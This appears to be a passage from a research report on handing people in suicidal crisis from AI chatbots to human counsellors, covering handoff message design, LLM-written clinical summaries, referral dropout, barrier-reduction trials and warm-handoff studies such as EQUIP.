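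A template that staff like in principle can still fail in use. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025) report in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* that doctors at a large city hospital used a written I-PASS form 45% of the time during a pilot and dropped it when the pilot ended. In interviews, they complained about having to write notes on stable patients. A night doctor might cover 100 patients and needed to know which few the day team was worried about. Several doctors preferred the chat function in the electronic record, partly because the other doctor could answer. Software would fill in the form every time, but it could still give the responder more text than they can use.

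### What senders leave out

Doctors without training in handoffs leave out a lot of essential information. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) reports on a simulation in Geneva in which 30 doctors acted out the start of a Friday night shift and then handed six patients over to a colleague. Three senior doctors agreed on what each handoff should contain. Judged against that list, only 37% of what the participants said was relevant, and they passed on only 52% of the essentials. 54% of the handoffs had no contingency plan. Nearly all began with the patient's history, and about half mentioned severity only at the end.

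The list is open to argument, since experts often disagree about what is essential. But supervisors, who had an average of 6.5 more years in practice, did no better on this measure than residents. When participants received their own handoff at the start of the exercise, all of them asked questions, but only one checked what they had heard by summarising any of it back, and only for a single patient.

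Senders also tend to think they have been clearer than they have. Huber and colleagues cite Chang and colleagues (2010), who found that interns failed to get across the most important fact about a patient 60% of the time, although they were convinced they had succeeded. A hint can seem like a complete message to someone who already knows the patient. "Keep an eye on her" is clear enough to a doctor who has worried about her breathing all day, but the night doctor may not know what to watch for.

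AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) reports that structured handoffs pass on more information, though they can take longer and senders still leave things out. A form can even cause omissions, because a sender filling in the boxes may forget an important fact that has no box.

Written messages also have limits. Patterson and Wears (2010) argue that a handoff serves several functions besides moving information, such as settling who is accountable and giving a newcomer the chance to spot a mistake. Neither works well unless the receiver can ask questions, which is impossible if the notice provides no way to reply.

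### Language models as senders

If an AI system briefs a counsellor, a language model will probably write the message. Research on this comes mostly from hospitals, where models summarise medical records for staff. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), Hartman, Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, to write the notes that emergency doctors send with a patient to a ward. Three emergency physicians then compared 50 of the model's notes with notes doctors had written about the same patients.

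The model's notes had a 9.6% rate of incorrect content, against 2.0% for the doctors' notes. The physician reviewers rated the model's notes slightly less useful, at 4.04 out of 5 compared with 4.36. They worried more about omissions and faulty logic than about invented facts, which were rare and which they thought mostly harmless. In 8.7% of ratings for completeness and 7.3% of those for logic, they judged that the flaw could put the patient at significant risk if nobody corrected it. They gave no doctor's note such a low rating on either measure.

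Automated scores gave the opposite result and were higher for the model's notes than for the doctors'. These scores mostly measure how closely a text matches a reference text or its source, so doctors' notes score lower because they are terse and draw on knowledge that is not in the record. A developer should therefore have clinicians read a sample of the messages before trusting a score.

Later models do better, at least on short summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the sentence that opens an emergency doctor's notes on a patient. Physicians who did not know who wrote which sentence rated the model's higher than the original doctor's for accuracy (4.18 out of 5, against 3.40), completeness and usefulness. They preferred the model's sentence in 50 of 99 cases and the doctor's in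 38. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the reviewers checked both sentences against the old records available to the model. The doctor had also met the patient, and may have included details missing from those records.

An early version of the system confused past events with the current visit, until the researchers added examples to its instructions. The same mistake would be dangerous in a message about suicide, which could describe an attempt from five years ago as one from tonight.

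Three hospitals in Taiwan use a model for routine nursing handovers. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts the notes from the patient's records, with instructions not to add values, assumptions or inferences. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average time per patient fell from around four minutes to around two. Nurses review every draft, and they changed between 51% and 86% of them, depending on the hospital, shift and month. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many changes corrected errors, and some may have been minor additions. A chatbot that messages a responder in the middle of the night has no nurse to review the message before it is sent.

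It may be harder to stop an AI from presenting uncertain information as certain than to stop it from making things up. Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, wrote instructions for several models and tested them on artificial conversations between nurses. They scored the models from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing something or reporting something that was not there. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at checking whether a handover had covered the items on a checklist, and 0.84 at finding explicit gaps, such as a nurse not knowing a patient's allergies. It scored only 0.41 at finding uncertain statements of all kinds, including vague and hedged ones. Two experienced nurses barely agreed on which statements were uncertain, so the task is hard for people too.

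Hedges are easy to lose in a summary. "I think I took maybe four" becomes "took four tablets", and "I'd probably never do it" becomes "denies intent". The summary is shorter and clearer than what the user wrote, but a counsellor who reads it may not ask the question the hedge should have prompted.

Conway and colleagues also point out that the two kinds of checklist error have different consequences. If a model wrongly marks an item as missing, someone wastes a few seconds asking about it again, but if it wrongly marks the item as covered by the nurses, nobody asks about it. They suggest that the software should link each item to the passage it came from and label it "detected", "not detected" or "requires verification".

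Sending the whole transcript would avoid errors in the summary, but a counsellor would not have time to read it. In Golchini and colleagues' study, each patient's records averaged about 5,600 words, which would take 23 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Weeks of conversation with a chatbot could be much longer. A short message with links to the relevant passages would let the counsellor check a doubtful point, if the user has agreed to share those passages.

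### A worked message

Suppose a user named Maya opens a chatbot at eleven on a Thursday evening. Over half an hour, she writes that she lost her job on Monday and has been thinking about ending her life since then. She has tablets at home. When the chatbot asks whether she might act on these thoughts tonight, she replies, "I don't think so, not tonight." When it asks whether she has taken anything, she changes the subject. She says her partner moved out in the spring and mentions a time at university when she "ended up in hospital". Last week she rang a helpline and gave up after 20 minutes on hold. She does not want to ring her sister, who she thinks would panic. She agrees to a text chat with a counsellor and gives her phone number in case the chat drops.

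The table shows a message the system could send the counsellor. The last column shows what Maya's sister should receive if Maya later agrees to involve her.

| Part | What the counsellor receives | Basis | What her sister receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Please join the chat now. Thoughts of suicide, with tablets at home. | System's judgement, from what Maya said | Maya is having a very hard time and would like to hear from you tonight. |
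| Summary | Lost her job on Monday and has thought about ending her life since. Asked about tonight: "I don't think so, not tonight." | Maya said this | Nothing |
| Inferences | May live alone (partner moved out in the spring). May have attempted suicide before ("ended up in hospital" at university). | System inferred this; Maya has not confirmed it | Nothing |
| Unknown | Has she taken anything tonight? Asked, no answer. Alcohol, type of tablets, current address: not asked. | Gaps in the conversation | Nothing |
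| Already tried | Rang a helpline last week and gave up after 20 minutes on hold. Does not want to ring her sister. | Maya said this | Nothing |
| Next steps | First ask whether she has taken anything. Then talk about putting the tablets out of reach. | System's suggestion | Nothing about the tablets, unless Maya wants her sister to look after them |
| If contact fails | If the chat drops, ring the number she gave. If she does not answer, follow your service's emergency procedure. | Maya agreed to the call; the service decides the rest | How to reach Maya, and whom to call if she does not answer or is in danger |

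The counsellor can read this in under a minute. It keeps the I-PASS order and adds separate places for what the system inferred and what it does not know. Maya's answer about tonight appears in her own words, because "no plan for tonight" would sound more definite than she did. Each inference appears with the remark it is based on, so the counsellor can see how little evidence supports it.

The message also separates questions that Maya did not answer from questions that nobody asked. Her silence about whether she has taken anything is a reason for concern, and the counsellor should ask about it first. Her address may be missing only because the chatbot never asked for it. Models are fairly good at checking a conversation against a list, so the software could run that check before it sends the message and ask Maya for her address while she waits. It should not delay the connection to do this.

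An ambulance dispatcher would need the facts in a different order, starting with the address, then what the person has taken and when, and whether they are awake and breathing normally. The dispatcher doesn't need to know about the job loss or the helpline queue.

### Letting the user check it

Hospital read-back involves two clinicians, but here the user knows the facts best, so Maya should be able to read and correct the message before it is sent. She might explain that she has a flatmate and that she was in hospital with appendicitis, which would show that both inferences were reasonable but wrong. Without her correction, the counsellor would have begun with a false history of suicide attempts. The message should use plain words, because a label such as "high-risk" would give the counsellor little information and could upset Maya.

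The choice is harder if Maya deletes something true, such as the mention of the tablets. If the system sends it anyway, it breaks its promise to let her decide. If it removes the fact without comment, the counsellor may assume that she has no means of suicide at hand. As a compromise, the system could leave the fact out but tell the counsellor that Maya edited the summary, after telling Maya that it will do so. The counsellor can then ask her directly about means of suicide, as a crisis counsellor ordinarily would.

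Checking should not delay urgent help. If Maya had written that she had already taken the tablets, the system should have urged her to call an ambulance at once and left any corrections until later.

The counsellor can check the information a second time by opening with a short read-back to Maya: "I've read that you lost your job on Monday and that you've been thinking about suicide since. Is that right?" Maya can then correct the account without having to tell the whole story again. The read-back also makes it harder for her to play down her distress. It does not by itself mean that the counsellor has accepted responsibility for her.

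The responder could get this information without the chatbot company and the crisis line sharing records. The chatbot could write the summary for the user, who could paste it into the helpline's chat or read it out over the phone. This would put more work on someone in distress, and some people would not do it, but nothing would leave the conversation unless the user sent it.

### What to withhold from a friend or relative

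Unlike a counsellor, Maya's sister has no training in how to weigh an uncertain history and no professional duty to keep it private. If she learned that Maya "may have attempted suicide before", she could not judge how likely it was, and Maya could not take the disclosure back. Quotations from the conversation could also hurt her or start an argument when Maya needs support. The message to her should contain only what she needs to act: that Maya would like to hear from her, how to reach Maya, and whom to call if she cannot.

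It is difficult to decide whether to tell a relative about the tablets. A relative who lives nearby can take them away, which an online counsellor cannot do, so withholding this information could leave them within Maya's reach. But sharing it also reveals much of what she may want to keep private, and it could put her at risk if the relative is abusive. The system should ask her about this separately, because she may be willing to let her sister know that she is struggling but not how she has thought of dying.

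## Where people are lost between referral and care

A well-written message to the counsellor won't help Maya if she closes the chat before anyone joins. Linkage means that a person reaches the service they were referred to, and dropout means that they are lost on the way there or during the care that should follow. Both depend on what the person thinks and does after the referral, which the chatbot may never learn.

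### Seven steps

A person who gets a referral has to notice it, accept that they need help, be willing to use that service, make contact, get an answer, attend whatever the service arranges, and continue for as long as they need it. Someone who only wants to talk to a crisis counsellor tonight needs just the first five steps, unless the counsellor refers them on for treatment.

| Step | An example of how someone drops out |
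|---|---|
| Notice the referral | Scrolls past a banner they have seen many times |
| Accept the need | Thinks other people have more serious problems |
| Be willing to use this service | Fears that the counsellor will send the police |
| Make contact | Opens the number but cannot face pressing "call" |
| Get an answer | Gives up after 20 minutes on hold |
| Attend | Never receives a date for the appointment |
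| Continue | Goes once and does not return |

If *r*₁ is the share of people who complete the first step, *r*₂ the share of those who then complete the second, and so on, the share who complete all seven is:

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ × *r*₄ × *r*₅ × *r*₆ × *r*₇

Each rate counts only people who completed the previous step, so losses that look tolerable at any one step compound into a large overall loss. If every step keeps 90% of people, 48% complete all seven, and if every step keeps 80%, only 21% do. If six steps keep 90% but one keeps 10%, about 5% complete all seven.

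Raising the rate at any step by a tenth of its value raises the total by a tenth. But a step that keeps 10% of people could double its rate three times, so it has far more room to improve than one that already keeps 90%. A company that makes its helpline link easier to tap will gain little if most users don't think they need a helpline. Gains at an early step may also shrink later, because people who needed persuading to make contact are probably more likely to hang up while they wait.

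The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, has an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that about 3,800 people complete it each month. About 70% of them, or 2,660 people, have scores that indicate severe suicidal thoughts. Fewer than 10% of those, so at most 266 people, go on to the page about contacting the helpline, and the rest drop out before a counsellor could answer.

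Because the service is anonymous, nobody knows how many of the 266 then call or start a chat. If half do, and 80% of those get an answer, about 106 people would talk to a counsellor, which is 4% of the 2,660.

Some people who leave the site already have help. In a later trial among visitors with severe suicidal thoughts, 42% were already in treatment and another 12% were on a waiting list. But these people had gone to a suicide prevention website and taken a test there. A chatbot user who sees a banner during a conversation about exams hasn't gone looking for a helpline, so a larger share of chatbot users could well be lost at the early steps.

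Multiplying these rates, up to the point where someone answers, gives the *q* in the threshold formula for deciding when to escalate. If the benefit is 20 times the harm, the threshold is 33% when *q* is 10%, compared with 4.8% if every handoff succeeded.

### Ordinary referrals fail too

Many patients referred to a heart or skin specialist don't get there, even though most have no particular reason to avoid going. In *Closing the Referral Loop*, Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018) analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule a specialist appointment after a primary care referral in one large health system. Of these attempts, 34.8% ended in a documented, completed appointment.

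The largest identifiable loss was among the 38.9% of cases with no appointment date in the records, and it had little to do with patients changing their minds. Of the 61.1% with a date, about 57% ended in a completed appointment, or about 34.8% of all cases. Even perfect attendance would have raised that total only to 61%. Long waits were also associated with low completion. Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024) gives a somewhat better general figure, with between a third and a half of referrals never completed.

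Estimates of how many people are lost to follow-up after leaving an emergency department vary widely. *A Health Records Review of Outpatient Referrals from the Emergency Department* found that 16.6% of patients with a specialist referral were lost, and it cites other studies with losses of 24% to 63%. Its figure is low partly because two unusually reliable clinics received about a third of the patients. These numbers cover specialist referrals in general. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that many people do not attend the follow-up care an emergency department refers them to after a suicidal crisis. They may have reasons to stay away that a patient with a broken wrist does not have, such as shame or a bad experience on a psychiatric ward.

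A chatbot refers people from a distance, but distance alone does not seem to explain why patients complete fewer colonoscopy referrals after telehealth visits. In *Completion of Recommended Tests and Referrals in Telehealth vs In-Person Visits*, patients completed 39.8% of these referrals within a year of a telehealth visit, compared with 56.9% after an in-person visit. But they also completed 56.7% of those that doctors ordered without any visit, and referrals for suspicious skin lesions showed no significant gap between telehealth and in-person visits.

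Many people are also lost at the last step. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which the most common number of therapy sessions per patient was one.

### Why people say no

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. They surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used an AI chatbot for emotional support in the past year. About half had thought about suicide during that year. Participants explained why they had turned to AI instead of a person. Their reasons probably overlap with people's reasons for refusing a referral, though the two questions aren't quite the same.

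The most common reason was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%), followed by fear of judgement or misunderstanding (53.0%). Far fewer selected cost (30.7%) or long waits for professional help (29.2%). Most of these people already had some access to care, since 71.3% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Only 40.1% said they had nobody they trusted to talk to, so many had someone but did not want to burden or worry that person. However, the questionnaire offered more reasons about relationships than about access, which may have skewed the results.

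About one in five (21.3%) were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that going into hospital would leave nobody to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Neither a crisis number nor an assurance that hospitalisation is rare solves that problem. Teenagers may instead fear that their caregivers will automatically become involved, which Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) lists among the reasons young people avoid in-person mental health care.

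Ajmani and colleagues heard similar accounts from 53 people who had used AI during a mental health crisis. A third had feared judgement from other people, and about as many had no access to a professional or peer at the time. Sometimes the obvious person to call was the cause of the crisis, as it was for one respondent whose only support was a boyfriend. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to use one. The researchers recruited AI users through a mental health charity, so people who prefer helplines were unlikely to take part.

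The Koko trial and a trial on the Dutch helpline's website tested messages meant to overcome these objections, and both also asked people what was stopping them.

| Reason | Koko users, 2017 | Dutch self-test users, 2022 | American AI users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not want to burden or worry others | – | – | 62.4% |
| Just wants to chat | 53.1% | – | – |
| Fears judgement, or that people will find out | – | 11.0% | 53.0% |
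| Fears the police or other consequences | 42.5% | – | 21.3% |
| Thoughts too intense, or scared to talk about feelings | 30.7% | 18.9% | – |
| Problem not serious enough | – | 27.1% | 27.7% |
| Doubts that the service can help, or distrusts professionals | 19.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Would rather solve it alone | – | 12.3% | – |
| Has no phone | 13.7% | – | – |

A dash means there is no comparable figure. The Dutch visitors could choose only one reason, which makes their percentages lower. All such surveys can miss common reasons, because people can only tick what the researchers thought to list. Neither trial offered "I don't want to be a burden", the most common answer in the 2026 survey.

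These reasons also belong to different steps. Someone who thinks their problem is too minor has not accepted that they need help, while someone who fears the police accepts the need but is not willing to use the service. Someone without a phone may be willing but unable to call. A larger "call" button would help none of the three, although a text chat might help the person without a phone.

### Which response users prefer

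Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to imagine telling a chatbot, "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it", and to rank six possible responses. The favourite response acknowledged what the user had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants were divided on an immediate connection to a human, with 21.8% ranking it first and 24.8% last.

To compare groups, the researchers sorted the six responses into three that offered resources or a handoff and three that kept the conversation going or tailored it to the user. Each person's score was the average rank of the second three minus the average rank of the first three. Scores can range from +3, for someone who ranks all the resource and handoff options highest, to −3 for the reverse.

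| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more markers of risk | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were less keen on escalation, but their average score of +0.07 means they were evenly balanced, not opposed. The score also combines a phone number on the screen with a live connection to a person, so developers cannot tell from it which option people at higher risk would rather avoid.

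These rankings are stated preferences about a hypothetical conversation, not evidence of what keeps people safe. A person may dislike an interruption that would save their life, or like a conversation that leaves them no safer. But the rankings do help predict refusal. If the people who most need a responder are the least enthusiastic about one, many of them are likely to decline a handoff.

In the survey, nearly everyone who had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support approved of it, but people who saw this more often were no more likely to report contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. Chatbots may make that suggestion mainly to users who have mentioned a good friend, so the suggestion may not have caused the contact. The association is still a reason to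 test referrals to friends, relatives and peers as well as to services.

### How chatbots respond to a refusal

Nepal and colleagues tested 17 current chatbots in September 2026 with a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused every referral, up to ten times. The chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of the 2,550 conversations. After that, they differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, whereas Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still recommending it after the tenth.

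The Claude models seldom repeated the referral after the user refused it, but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but once the user changed the subject it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Neither pattern is clearly better. Chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support, which could make outside help seem less necessary. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

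Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to seek outside help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was making it difficult. Without asking, a chatbot cannot distinguish a user who fears the police from one who thinks the problem is trivial.

The simulated user gave little explanation and never softened, whereas a real person might volunteer a reason. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions and safety features that consumer apps add. Even so, 2.0% is low enough that asking would probably still be uncommon with real users and consumer apps.

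### Trials of messages that answer the objection

A barrier reduction intervention is a short message that asks why someone will not use a service and then responds to their reason. Jaroszewski and colleagues tested one on the Koko app, which randomly assigned users to one of two versions when they joined and later flagged 1,580 of them. Both groups of flagged users saw a list of crisis services. The control group then continued using the app, while the other group got a question about how likely they were to try the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely", and they continued without a further message.

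Everyone else in that group saw a menu of five common concerns, each with a reply of two or three sentences. Those who feared a police visit, for instance, could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. The menu left out one common objection, that the user was not in danger and could cope alone. The researchers could not know whether a user was wrong about this, and they worried that contradicting it would feel dismissive.

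Several hours later, Koko asked both groups whether they had tried any of the services. Of those who answered, 48.9% in the message group said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group. That is a relative increase of 23%, or one extra user of crisis services for every 11 people. But only 41.3% of the flagged users answered. If none of the others had used a service, the rates would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra user for every 23 people. The results are also self-reported, and one of the three researchers co-founded Koko.

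The effect on reluctant users may be larger than the 23% suggests, because a fifth of the message group never saw the menu. In the message group, 69.0% of the "very likely" users and 43.3% of the others reported using a service. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and they behaved the same way, then about 32% of its reluctant users used a service, compared with 43% in the message group. It also follows that many people who say they won't use a crisis service do so within hours.

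Van der Burgt and colleagues adapted the idea for the Dutch self-test in late 2022. They randomised 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and little inclination to contact the helpline. Both groups had to choose a reason for their reluctance. The control group then read general advice, while the other group read a reply to the reason they chose, with quotations from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone chose between buttons marked "exit" and "helpline".

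The tailored reply did not increase use of the helpline button. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% pressed it after the tailored reply and 35.7% after the general advice. People who read the tailored reply did rate themselves as more likely to contact the helpline later, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This is weak evidence that they would contact it, because Koko users predicted their own behaviour poorly.

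Chance alone does not easily explain the different results. Koko's message increased the odds of using a crisis service by about 45%, while the Dutch results are compatible with an increase of at most 18% in the odds of using the button. However, the two trials measured different things. The Koko trial counted use of any listed crisis service over several hours, while the Dutch trial counted only whether a visitor tapped the button for a single helpline. A visitor who thought it over and called the next morning would count as a failure.

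The control groups also differed, and this may matter more. Koko's control group was not asked about their intentions, so the trial tested the questions and the replies together. In the Dutch trial, both groups named their reason, so it tested only the tailored reply. Perhaps being asked helps, and the wording of the reply matters little. Two other results fit this explanation. On Koko, neither the type nor the number of concerns people explored had a detectable relation to whether they used a service. And about a third of the Dutch participants who finished pressed the helpline button, although all had been reluctant, while fewer than one in ten ordinary self-test users with severe thoughts even open the contact page.

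That last comparison is not a fair test, because people who volunteer for a study differ from other visitors. But 22% pressed the button even if everyone who quit the trial early is counted as a refusal. A developer could add a plain question followed by an unavoidable choice between "exit" and "helpline" with almost no effort, and test it against a banner within weeks.

The objections differed too. Dutch visitors most often said that their problems were not serious enough. Koko's researchers had judged a similar objection too difficult to answer in a few sentences, and it is harder to persuade someone that they deserve help than to correct a false belief about the police.

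In one trial, online access to a trained counsellor did not make students more likely to start treatment either. King, Eisenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Bridge to Mental Health for College Students*, randomised 3,363 students at four American universities who were at risk of suicide and not in treatment. Both groups could see feedback on their screening results, and one group could also exchange online messages with a counsellor trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Six months later, 31.1% of the students with access to a counsellor had started treatment, compared with 31.9% of the others.

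Only 21% of the students with access wrote to the counsellor. Those who did were more likely to start treatment, but they had also been more depressed and more willing to seek help at the start. Low take-up can hide a real benefit, because if the conversations had raised the treatment rate by ten percentage points among the fifth who used them, the rate for the whole group would have risen by only two points. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect that. Some students asked whether the counsellor was a bot. The counsellors were real people, but their replies were delayed and came only as text.

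Social media companies face a similar problem, since many platforms automatically show a hotline to people who search for or post about suicide. Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) note in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* that little research had examined whether young people use these hotlines. They ran a randomised test of an alternative, a brief programme that users complete in one session on the platform.

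None of these trials involved a modern chatbot. Koko and the Dutch helpline used fixed texts, and the students wrote to human counsellors between 2015 and 2018. A language model can ask an open question, understand a reason that no fixed menu lists, and answer it at once. It can also give a confident wrong answer, such as telling a user in another country that the local crisis line rarely involves the police. There is still no evidence on whether language models do better. A later trial of a similar message on RallyPoint, a network for American service members and veterans, lists 29 participants, according to Syfrah, which is far too few to detect an effect the size of Koko's. In October 2026, Nepal and colleagues still described the best way to continue after a refusal as untested.

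### Conversations that prepare a user for human help

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have the chatbot stay with a reluctant user and work towards human contact. Ajmani and colleagues describe the chatbot as a bridge, drawing on the stages of change model, in which people think about a change, prepare for it and then act. On this view, a good crisis response leaves the user better prepared to take a positive step, such as calling a friend, and further from any harmful one, even if the user does not call anyone during the conversation. The 16 mental health experts they interviewed stressed that the aim should be contact with other people.

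Kaveladze and colleagues model their chatbot on community helpers, such as teachers and religious leaders who learn to recognise a crisis and connect people with support. The chatbot would ask directly about risk, keep talking before and during the referral, and look for options the user finds realistic, such as a peer group or a telehealth appointment. It could rehearse a call to a crisis line with the user. It would also say that trained people are more reliable than software, and recommend emergency care when necessary, even if the user objected.

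Varadarajan and colleagues also suggest ways to address the fear of being a burden. The chatbot could help a user choose someone safe, write that person a short message, and ask whether they have time to talk. They cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. Those experiments did not involve suicidal crises, and some relationships are unsafe, so a chatbot should not promise that a friend will respond well.

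Such a conversation with Maya could be brief. Her complaint about helplines was the time on hold, so reassuring her about the police or giving her the same number wouldn't help. Offering a text chat, with an honest estimate of the wait, would address her complaint.

The support for these proposals comes mostly from interviews, surveys and analogy. There is also some evidence that a bare referral can do harm. Kaveladze and colleagues cite *Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (2020), which followed 126,060 people who reached a mental health screening tool through the Bing search engine. Those whose tool referred them to in-person care were later 73% more likely, at any given time, to search for ways to end their lives. But people were not randomly assigned to the tools, and tools that recommend in-person care may attract people who are already more unwell, so the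 study is a better reason to run a trial than to remove referrals.

The main objection to bridging is that it takes time. A person who has already taken an overdose needs an ambulance, and spending ten minutes discussing how they feel about calling one could kill them. Others are ready to call when they first see the number and may lose their nerve during a long preparation. Koko's designers therefore showed the crisis services before asking about barriers. They did not send the message to willing users because they thought it would be unethical to put any obstacle between those users and help.

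A chatbot could follow the same order by showing the number first, keeping it on the screen, and asking about obstacles only if the user hesitates. If the user may already have been harmed or is about to act, it should urge them to get emergency help and leave other questions aside. This removes most of the delay for people who are willing to call, but the chatbot has to recognise the emergency, and a user who conceals an overdose could still lose vital minutes in conversation.

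This order does not prevent a slower kind of delay. More than half of Koko's reluctant users said they just wanted to chat, and a chatbot can satisfy that wish indefinitely. In the 2026 survey, 16.3% of participants said that AI was their only support, and 70% of those had thought about suicide in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that people relied more on AI when it encouraged them to keep talking to it. Users could stay in a bridging conversation instead of moving on to a human responder, and a company that measures satisfaction or conversation length would count that as a success. To find out whether this happens, a trial would have to compare a bridging conversation with an immediate referral and record how many people reached a human responder and how long they took.

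## Connecting the person directly instead of giving a number

A bridging conversation can prepare a user to contact a helpline, but the user still has to make the call. In a warm handoff, the sender makes the call and stays with the person until someone answers. Clinics have done this for years, and researchers have tested direct connection in randomised trials, mostly with people who smoke. In those trials, direct connection got many more people to a service, but the evidence that it left them better off was much weaker.

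### How a warm handoff works

The sender starts by explaining why another person could help and asking for permission. In PBGH's *Ideal Warm Handoff* (2024), a role-play script for primary care clinics, a doctor offers a patient who sleeps badly an introduction to a team member and asks, "Would that be OK with you?" The doctor goes into the hallway to brief the colleague only after the patient agrees.

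The sender then introduces the patient to the receiving professional and repeats the main points in front of the patient, who can correct them. Children Now's *Warm Handoffs* (2025), a review of the method in services for young children, includes a ten-step workflow for a planned meeting. The receiving professional reads the information beforehand, the family can add to or correct what the sender says, and by the end the receiving professional has the main responsibility for further contact. When the service is elsewhere, the sender can call it with the parent, help them ask their questions, and discuss the call with them afterwards.

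The sender leaves once the person and the responder are talking. The person may end up alone in a queue if the sender leaves earlier, and may keep talking to the sender instead of the responder if the sender stays much longer.

If a chatbot did this for Maya, it would ask whether a counsellor could join, tell her how long the wait was, and send the summary she had checked. It would keep talking with her until the counsellor's first message appeared, then introduce them and stop replying.

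### The EQUIP trial

The EQUIP trial compared a live connection with a good ordinary referral. In two large Kansas hospitals, it randomised 1,054 smokers who wanted to stay off cigarettes after going home. *Using “warm handoffs” to link hospitalized smokers with tobacco treatment after discharge* (Richter, Faseru and colleagues, 2012) describes the procedure for each group.

In the warm handoff group, a hospital counsellor spent about five minutes checking for withdrawal symptoms and explaining what would happen. The counsellor then rang the state quitline, a free phone service for people giving up smoking, said that a hospital patient was on the line, transferred the call to the patient's phone and left the room. During the call, which lasted about 20 minutes, the patient enrolled and, if there was time, had a first counselling session. The hospital counsellor then came back for five minutes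 to ask how it had gone and whether the patient wanted a prescription for medication to help them stay off cigarettes.

In the fax group, the hospital counsellor gave each patient a 20-minute session in person and helped them plan how to stay off cigarettes. On the day of discharge, the counsellor faxed the patient's details to the quitline, which rang the patient at home. This is already much closer to a warm handoff than giving someone a number, because the patient only has to answer the phone.

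| Outcome | Warm handoff | Fax referral |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled with the quitline | 99.6% | 59.6% |
| Used medication after discharge | 25% | 32% |
| Not smoking at six months, confirmed by a biochemical test | 25.4% | 25.3% |
| Cost to the hospital per patient | $5.77 | $9.41 |

The live connection enrolled almost everyone and cost the hospital less, presumably because the quitline took over most of the counselling. The extra cost per extra person enrolled was 14 cents. Patients in the warm handoff group also tended to complete more quitline calls, although the bedside call may account for some of the difference. In another hospital programme, however, 40% of the 134 smokers who enrolled in counselling through a warm transfer took only one call.

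About one in four patients in each group was not smoking at six months, so the extra enrolment produced no detectable increase in quitting. The results are compatible with anything from 18% fewer quitters to 24% more, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Richter and colleagues had expected patients who tried the quitline in hospital to accept more calls at home and be more likely to quit.

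The fax group also did unusually well. Staff at one of the two hospitals had earlier followed up patients they referred by fax, and only 5% said they had used the quitline. The trial admitted only people who wanted to stay off cigarettes, and researchers checked that staff carried out both kinds of referral properly. The gap in enrolment could therefore be wider in an ordinary hospital.

### Which later step failed

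The table shows that the warm handoff group used less medication, which is one clue to the missing benefit. *Critical steps in the path to using cessation pharmacotherapy* (Liebmann, Scheuermann and colleagues, 2019) followed the trial's patients through three steps to find where the difference arose. An odds ratio below 1 means patients in the warm handoff group were less likely to complete the step.

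| Step | Share of all patients | Odds ratio, warm handoff against fax (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Received medication in hospital | 24.4% | 0.92 (0.67 to 1.25) |
| Left with a prescription | 31.2% | 1.02 (0.75 to 1.38) |
| Used medication a month later | 28.2% | 0.57 (0.41 to 0.79) |

Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to get medication in hospital and to go home with a prescription, but fewer patients in the warm handoff group used medication at home. Liebmann and colleagues think this is probably because these patients had less time with the hospital counsellors, who may have stressed medication more than the quitline's counsellors did.

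The odds ratio of 0.57 probably overstates the problem. It comes from an analysis that adjusts for the number of quitline calls, which the handoff itself seems to have increased. Without adjustment, the odds ratio is 0.70, which is still a clear difference.

The drop in medication use explains only a little of the missing benefit, though. Liebmann and colleagues cite a review in which adding nicotine replacement to hospital counselling raised quit rates by 54%. If medication helped EQUIP's patients that much, a seven-point drop in medication use would have lowered the quit rate by less than one percentage point.

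The counselling session that the fax group received in hospital may matter more. It covered much of the same material as the quitline's first call, so the warm handoff mainly changed who gave the first 20 minutes of counselling. A trial that compared a warm handoff with only a printed number, without counselling, might have found a difference in quitting.

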